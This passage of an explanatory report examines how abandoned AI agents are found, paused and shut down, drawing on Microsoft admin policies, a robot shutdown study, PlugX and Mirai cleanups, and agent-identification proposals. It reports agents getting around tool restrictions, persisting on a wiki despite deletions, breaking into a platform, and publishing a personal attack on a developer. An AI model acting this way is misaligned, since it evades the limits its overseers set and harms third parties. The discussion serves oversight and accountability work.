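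The harm an agent can cause also changes the incentives of the administrator deciding whether to shut it down. Nobody is likely to blame an administrator for leaving an unused server on, but if an agent sends a customer's data to a stranger a month after the administrator noticed the agent, people will ask why it was still running. That should make administrators more willing to act, although it could also discourage people from looking for abandoned agents.

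### Pausing it

The steps for shutting down an AI agent are much simpler than those for a server. An administrator signs in, opens the list of agents, selects one and clicks "Disable", according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. Re-enabling the agent restores its access. Shutting down a server at Barclays once took a series of change tickets, and an old server might not restart.

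The administrator can also revoke only some of the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let it act in other systems).

| What the administrator removes | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send mail | Replies to customers | Reading mail and changing records |
| Permission to change records | Changes to the records | Replies, perhaps based on outdated records |
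| The agent's account | Logins with that account | Anything the agent can do with a separate key or another account |
| The program or machine it runs on | Everything that copy of the agent does | Use of its credentials by another copy, or a restart by a scheduler |

Removing the agent's permission to send is a good first step because it stops the most public kind of harm while the administrator investigates. This is like disconnecting a server from the network but leaving it powered on. In the second survey, 49 percent of organizations said they would contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, and 42 percent said they would shut down the computing environment it runs in. Only 33 percent could remove or change its access rules in real time, and a few had no way to revoke access.

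Partial measures can also leave staff thinking that an agent is off when it isn't. *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365*, by Rencore, which sells tools for managing Microsoft's systems, describes a "half-decommissioned" agent. Someone has turned off its mailbox account, so it appears to be gone, but its underlying identity is still enabled and can use any permissions of its own.

An agent may also find another way to do what an administrator has blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. In others, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Claude was getting around obstacles during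 a task rather than trying to avoid being shut down, so the cases are weak evidence that an agent would resist a pause. But they suggest that an agent that loses one permission might use another to finish the task. If the administrator doesn't know what else the agent can reach, it is safer to disable its whole account and stop the program.

Blocking every agent at once has gaps too. Microsoft's access rules for agents do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because the system treats the request as the user's, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. Microsoft also warns that disabling agents across an organization can push teams to run them under less transparent accounts, which would make abandoned agents harder to find.

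Once the agent is off, the administrator can wait for complaints, as in a scream test. Complaints should come sooner than for most servers, because an agent that handles mail every day has users who would notice within days. But those users are customers, who will call the sales department rather than IT. The sales staff need to know about the pause, or they will apologize for slow replies without telling the administrator.

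Other agents are less likely than people to report a problem after the shutdown. One that relies on the updated customer records may retry its request, skip it, or continue with old data. The administrator should therefore check the logs of connected systems for failed requests, as well as waiting for people to report problems. Some dependent agents may belong to other organizations. Microsoft lets developers create many agents from one template, called a blueprint, and Entra Diff notes that disabling a blueprint globally can make related agents at other companies fail.

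Pausing an agent raises two practical problems that servers don't really have. If the administrator announces the pause by writing to the shared mailbox, the agent will read the announcement and may reply. And if the agent is turned back on after a week, it may answer a week of old messages, including ones the sales staff have already dealt with, so someone should clear the backlog first.

### Rules that stop an agent automatically

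Microsoft has begun to offer rules that shut down an agent unless someone keeps it running. Entra Diff describes a policy, still in preview, that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The year between shutdown and deletion gives even someone who uses the agent once a year time to discover that it is off.

Administrators have to enable the default inactivity policy, despite its name. Even then, it would not catch the sales coordinator's agent, which is active every day.

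A second, more useful set of rules, also in preview, lets administrators require a minimum number of sponsors for each agent and ask those sponsors to reconfirm periodically that they still need the agent. If an agent breaks the rules, the system sends notices, allows a grace period and then takes an enforcement action. This comes close to automatically blocking ownerless agents, provided that an administrator has set up the rules and chosen an action that stops the agent.

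These features are new. In March 2026, a Microsoft employee wrote in a public question-and-answer session that rules could detect a missing owner or long inactivity and then notify someone, flag the agent, or disable or delete it (Microsoft, 2026). In another session in May, Microsoft (2026) said that organizations still did the periodic reviews manually and that it planned to automate more of them. Few organizations can have used the newer policies for long, and there seem to be no results yet on how many agents they have stopped.

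Microsoft says in its guidance that a lifecycle policy is only a document unless it is enforced, and warns that blocking an agent may affect the people who depend on it. Sponsors can renew agents out of habit, as server owners do with servers, and renewing an agent is easier to justify because it always appears to be working.

The larger weakness is that the rules cover only agents with an identity in Entra, and in the second survey only 36 percent of organizations gave any of their agents dedicated accounts. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with its Copilot Studio to Entra identities. But a script that someone connected to a shared account would still have no sponsor and no end date.

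### Reluctance to switch off something that talks

People may hesitate to stop an agent because it can interact socially and object to being switched off, which a server doesn't do. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants …* with 85 participants, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and playing a question game with a small humanoid robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. Participants then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

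The robot then said to 43 of the 85 participants, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, while others were curious, surprised or afraid of doing something wrong. Among the participants who switched it off, those who had heard the plea waited 10 seconds on average, and the others about 5.

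A friendly manner made no significant difference to whether people left the robot on. People took longest to switch it off, about 14 seconds on average, when it had been cold and machinelike and then suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed. If so, a dull order-handling agent that objected to being shut down might unsettle an administrator more than a chatty one would. But each of the four groups had only about 20 people, and the delays in this group varied so much that a few slow participants could have produced the result.

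The experiment probably exaggerates how much a plea would matter at work. Participants had a free choice, and leaving the robot on had no consequences for them. Even so, 30 of the 43 switched it off. In an earlier study that Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. An administrator working from a change ticket is also following an instruction, and can disable an agent from a list of accounts without talking to it.

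Users' attachment to an agent is a more realistic obstacle. Many users were upset when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o, an older model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that its warmth "felt... human."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced within days that GPT-4o would return. He wrote in a post that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of the model's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that paying users had it back by August 12. VentureBeat adds that Altman promised plenty of notice before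 any future removal.

OpenAI did switch GPT-4o off, so the episode doesn't show that people can't bring themselves to switch off AI, as is sometimes claimed. The company reversed the decision because people were still using the model and complained, which is the response a scream test is designed to detect. Complaints about losing an AI system can be strong, and can come from attachment as well as practical need. Attachment seems a minor concern for the sales coordinator's agent, whose customers may not know it is an AI. It would matter more for an assistant that a whole department had chatted with every day for a year.

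### Would it be left running?

The agent will probably stay on, mainly because noticing it does not oblige anyone to act. The administrator was only reviewing accounts. The agent seems to be doing its job, so there is no obvious fault to report. Because keeping the agent costs the sales department nothing, the department may say it needs it. If the agent uses a shared account, stopping it takes work and could break something else. Four out of five organizations in the first survey had no formal process that would force a decision.

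The opposite case is that an agent is easy to pause. One person can do it in minutes and reverse it almost as quickly, and fear of harm gives that person a reason to act. Microsoft's scream test on servers is also encouraging, because nearly every machine drew a response within a month. When a system with no known owner stops working, someone who cares about it often comes forward.

AI companies have also restricted their own systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the unintended actions it reported in October 2026. Anthropic did so even though it considered the harm minimal, and the restriction presumably hindered its testing. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have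 paused some training and releases, though neither has stopped altogether.

OpenAI's monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

These examples offer limited reassurance about the sales coordinator's agent. Anthropic knew who was responsible for its evaluations, had evidence that something had gone wrong and was under public scrutiny. OpenAI's monitor reacts to suspicious behavior, so it would not react to an abandoned agent that politely answers customers. The examples show only that organizations can stop AI systems when a known owner has a reason to.

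The most likely outcome depends on how the organization set up the agent. If the agent has its own account and a sponsor who must reconfirm it, an administrator who raises a concern will probably get it paused within days, and it may stop even if nobody notices it. If it runs on a shared account with no sponsor and causes no visible trouble, it could well keep running for months after an administrator finds it. Organizations are more likely to switch off an abandoned agent that makes an embarrassing mistake than one that quietly wastes money, so the agents that run longest may be those that look most reliable.

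An organization could measure this fairly easily by recording every unknown agent it discovers over three months, then checking 90 days later which are still running and whether anyone has taken responsibility for them. The Alliance's surveys suggest that most large companies would find at least one.

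## When outsiders notice an agent whose operator is gone

Suppose the order-answering agent belonged to a small online shop that closed when its only owner died. The agent still runs on a rented server, sends requests to a company that hosts an AI model, and emails former customers and suppliers. Payments for the server and the model still come out of the shop's bank account. Inside an organization, an administrator could disable the agent's account and ask a manager for permission. Here, the people who see what the agent does can't stop it, and neither they nor the people who could stop it can ask its operator, the person or company that deployed it.

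*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split between websites and model providers. A website can see what an agent does there, but not which model provider or account is behind it. The model provider has logs for each account but can't see the agent's actions elsewhere, so it can't quickly match an outside complaint to the right session among many. When agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

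### What each outsider can do

Four kinds of outsiders are likely to come across the shop's agent. The table shows what each would normally see and control.

| Outsider | What it sees | What it can switch off | Why it might wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | The machine's traffic and the customer's billing details | The rented machine | The customer is paying, and the contract may not allow a shutdown without notice |
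| Model provider | The text that goes to and from the model | Access to its own models | The requests look like ordinary work |
| Payment firm | Amounts and payees | Future payments | Nobody has disputed a charge |
| Website or person the agent contacts | What the agent does there | The agent's access to that site or mailbox | Blocking the agent solves the problem locally |

The hosting company has the most direct control over the agent but little reason to use it. If the server costs $40 a month, the company earns $480 a year from a customer who never calls for support. In the previous section's example, the agent's expected harm was $5,000 a year, but here most of that harm would fall on people other than the hosting company. Stopping the agent would end that revenue, and it could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit if the operator was only on vacation.

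Each outsider may also assume that another will act. Suppose each of the four would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the agent if it were the only one who knew. If that chance drops to 10 percent because each thinks the others will probably deal with it, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 percent. The agent would then be more likely to keep running with four observers than with one. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever the individual chance falls below about 16 percent.

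A website's moderator can delete what unwanted agents post without being able to stop them. In the summer of 2026, agents believed to be OpenAI's used a dormant German wiki for software developers as a message board. A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and deleted pages by hand every evening for six weeks, according to Business Today (2026). The agents responded by creating backup pages. Fortune (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors tied to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. It apparently took someone at the company running the agents to stop them.

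OpenAI was still there to act. Volunteers looking for similar activity traced it to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could read the posts on most of the new sites but could not tell who was running the agents. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and an unknown operator may still be controlling the agents.

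The closest single case involves an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer's post on The Shamblog, describes how the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator had let the agent run with little supervision and had switched among models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

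The maintainer asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub then became inactive. If the operator had been dead, nobody would have received that request. The maintainer also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. Preserving evidence is a good reason not to delete an agent, but it doesn't usually require leaving the agent running, because a hosting company can usually suspend a machine and keep its disk.

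There seems to be no well-documented case of outsiders finding an AI agent still at work after its operator had disappeared. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses crimes involving AI agents, repeats a prediction that compares untraceable agents to space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten." The lack of cases could mean that abandoned agents are rare, or that outsiders can't tell them from agents whose operators are still around but don't answer email.

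### The PlugX worm

The best precedent is malicious software that kept running after its operators lost control of it. PlugX lets hackers run commands on other people's computers, and one version is a worm that spreads by itself through USB drives. Each infected computer regularly contacts a server at a fixed internet address to get commands. By September 2023 that server no longer responded, and the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7.

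*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), a set of slides by Sekoia's researchers, reports that their replacement server received about 1,000 requests per second. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses contacted it each day, and over 2.5 million contacted it in six months. The number of computers could be higher or lower, because a whole office can share one address and a computer's address can change.

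The researchers also found two ways to remove the worm. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, which a single reply from the server could trigger on any infected computer, but this left infected USB drives untouched. A second method could also clean a USB drive, but only if the drive was plugged in, and it would delete and move files on the drive. Sekoia could have started sending the first command at once, but it left the decision to national authorities because of the legal problems of altering strangers' computers, according to The Hacker News (2024).

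| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sekoia takes over the address |
| April 2024 | Sekoia publishes its findings and offers authorities a way to remove the worm |
| July 18, 2024 | French authorities begin removing it, working with Europol |
| August 28, 2024 | The FBI obtains its first US warrant |
| January 3, 2025 | The last of nine US warrants expires |

The worm therefore stayed in place for about ten months after the takeover. Sekoia spent part of that time watching the traffic and working out how to remove the worm, so legal caution does not account for all of the delay. After Sekoia published a solution, the wait was about three months in France and four in the United States.

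US law allowed the cleanup, but the process was laborious. A federal rule lets a judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers if they are in five or more court districts. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* shows that the FBI first tested the delete command to make sure it would not affect legitimate files. Each warrant the FBI sought lasted 14 days, and it promised to notify the computers' owners through their internet providers. The Justice Department says the operation cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks in total.

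Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected addresses, 22 were interested in removing the worm and 10 did so. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, nearly 11 per address, possibly because infected USB drives kept reinfecting the same computers or because several computers shared an address. Sekoia notes that the countries that took part were not the most heavily infected.

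Nobody whose computer had PlugX wanted it there, so in the earlier decision rule, the probability that someone needed the program was practically zero. Testing had also shown that deleting it was safe. Yet the worm stayed until someone had legal authority to remove it. Better evidence that an AI agent is unneeded may therefore not be enough to get an outsider to act.

In other respects, an abandoned agent should be easier to stop. PlugX ran on its victims' computers, so removing it meant changing other people's machines. The shop's agent runs on a hosting company's machine and depends on a model provider's service, and either company can cut it off without entering anyone else's computer. They need the right to suspend a customer, which their contracts may already give them, but not a warrant.

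But one command worked on every copy of PlugX, while each agent may need a separate investigation. Deleting the worm also took nothing useful away from its victims, but an agent may be doing something useful. If the shop's agent is telling customers how to get refunds, stopping it could hurt them.

PlugX was also not fully abandoned. Its operators had lost control of this server, but the FBI believed that the group behind the worm, which it linked to the Chinese government, was still active. The FBI asked the court to keep the operation secret so that the hackers would not change the worm. If an agent were fully abandoned, secrecy would be unnecessary, and publicity might help to find the operator's heir or a former colleague.

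Leaving such a program alone is also risky. SecurityWeek quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who gained control of the server could send commands to the infected computers. Similarly, if an agent fetches its instructions from the shop's website and the shop's domain lapses, a criminal who buys the domain may be able to give the agent new instructions.

### Notices and quarantine

Most outsiders who don't want to switch something off will start by sending a notice. The best test of whether notices work involved Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider with several million customers and randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to three groups.

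One group received an email about the infection. A second group received the same advice and was also quarantined. These customers could reach only 41 approved domains, including online banking and sites with security tools. If they tried to browse elsewhere, they saw a page explaining the problem. The third group heard nothing for 14 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
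|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Quarantine cut the share of customers still infected from 26 percent to 8 percent. Email made no detectable difference, but with only about 40 customers per group, the study was too small to rule out that email raised the cleanup rate by 10 or even 20 percentage points.

The result was weak partly because many people never saw the message. Çetin and colleagues later interviewed 16 customers from the email group, and only six remembered reading it, while all 18 interviewed from the matching quarantine group did. An interruption reached people whom a message had missed, as it did when InfluxData closed regions after emailing customers.

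The high cleanup rate without any notice is unlikely to hold for abandoned agents. Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, so some people probably got rid of the infection by unplugging a camera, whereas operators often set agents to start again whenever the machine restarts. Restarts can't fully explain the cleanup rate, because vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory usually caught Mirai again within an hour, while most customers' devices stayed clean. Çetin and colleagues could not explain this difference.

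Email should work even worse for the shop's agent, because the owner is dead. A relative might read the owner's email, but perhaps not at the address the hosting company has on file. Quarantine should still work, because it does not depend on a reply. It would stop the agent immediately, and the agent would stay off if nobody came forward.

The internet provider released customers from quarantine automatically after 30 days, even if they had not contacted it. This protects a customer who can't work out what to do, but it would put an abandoned agent back online. A hosting company that suspects a machine is abandoned should keep it suspended until someone asks for it.

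The study also shows why companies prefer email to quarantining. About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got an email. Some quarantined customers ran small businesses from home and lost income. Of the 137 customers quarantined in the experiment and an earlier phase, six threatened to cancel their contracts. Noroozian likewise concludes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantining works but is costly.

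The provider never quarantined its business customers, even though their devices stayed infected longest, with a median of 198 hours. Hosting companies may also be reluctant to interrupt businesses, which are likely to run agents. One compromise would be a scream test, in which the company sends a notice and briefly interrupts the machine before suspending it until the customer responds.

### Endings that nobody has to decide on

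The agent may also stop without anyone deciding to stop it, because its payments can lapse, its credentials can expire, or its model can be retired.

| Ending | How it stops the agent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | The hosting company or model provider closes the account | The account has plenty of money, the agent earns its own, or it runs on someone else's machine |
| Expired credentials | The agent can no longer log in to the systems it uses | The key has no end date, or the agent's software renews it |
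| Retired model | Requests to the old model fail | The provider redirects them to a newer model, or the agent runs its own copy |

Unpaid bills are probably the most dependable of these, but they can take a long time to appear. If the shop's account holds $10,000 and the agent costs $1,200 a year, the money will last more than eight years. A bank will normally freeze a dead customer's account, but only after someone reports the death. The agent would stop much sooner if its bills went to a credit card that expired.

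An abandoned agent is much more likely to stop if several things can end it. Suppose that each year there is a 30 percent chance that payment fails, a 20 percent chance that an essential credential expires and a 30 percent chance that the provider retires the model without a replacement. If these risks are independent, the agent has a 39 percent chance (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7) of lasting a year and a 6 percent chance of lasting three. If its credentials never expire and it runs its own model, only the payment risk remains, and its chance of lasting three years rises to 34 percent.

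An agent that runs its own model also has no model provider that could notice it or cut it off, but it needs a more powerful machine, which can use up its money sooner. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year, the shop's $10,000 would last only about 14 months. An agent would last longest on a machine that somebody else pays for without knowing it. PlugX lasted for years after its operators lost the server partly because its victims supplied the computers and the electricity.

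These endings can also be incomplete. If the shop's mailbox password expires but its other credentials still work, the agent may stop answering customers but keep ordering stock from suppliers. Nobody chooses the timing, so an agent could do harm for years before its money runs out, or stop in the middle of a task people rely on.

### Proposals for identifying agents

Several recent proposals would help outsiders find out who is behind an agent. The most concrete, from Chocron and colleagues, works as follows when nobody is trying to avoid detection.

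1. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. For example, it might reply to the shop's agent with the reference code RMA-7T4Q19.
2. It notes when the agent reads the message.
3. It sends the phrase and a narrow time window to the model provider.
4. The provider searches its logs for that phrase and finds the account that received it.
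5. The provider can then warn the account holder, restrict the account or suspend it.

In tests by Chocron and colleagues, distinctive phrases identified cooperative operators' agents almost perfectly. An operator who wants to hide could rewrite incoming text to remove odd phrases, so for such cases the researchers use the content itself as the marker, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone. The operator can't remove that marker without removing information the agent needs.

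This method suits abandoned agents well because a provider that finds the account can suspend it without knowing whether its holder is alive. But it works only if the provider keeps logs and cooperates, and it does not cover agents that run their own models. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which switched among providers, might also keep running on a second provider after the first had suspended it.

Other proposals would give the agent an ID from the start. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an ID could let people act against that agent alone, and could link the agent to any helper agents it starts. Websites could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. The paper acknowledges that attackers could steal IDs or use them to choose targets.

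*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, stresses the need to connect an agent's actions to a human, and compares this to the rules that make banks verify their customers. It points out that an agent calling itself Claude in a server's logs does not show that Anthropic told it to act. Similarly, about half of the agents' accounts on the German wiki had names referring to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence because anyone could have chosen them.

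Most of this is still at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too soon to tell whether identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale. NIST made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of AI agents.

An ID that leads to a dead shop owner is of limited use unless someone else can act. Microsoft's rule that a departed sponsor's manager takes over works only if there is a manager. These proposals are mainly about finding the responsible person, and none appears to set a deadline after which a hosting company must suspend an agent whose operator doesn't respond.

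A hosting company's contract could ask each customer who runs an agent to name a second contact, and could let the company suspend the machine if neither person answers a regular check within, say, 14 days. These checks would act much like an expiry date on a server. They would also catch a harmless agent that no outsider has noticed. But the company would lose income from customers who pay and never complain, so it might not adopt the checks unless a regulator required them or its competitors did the same.
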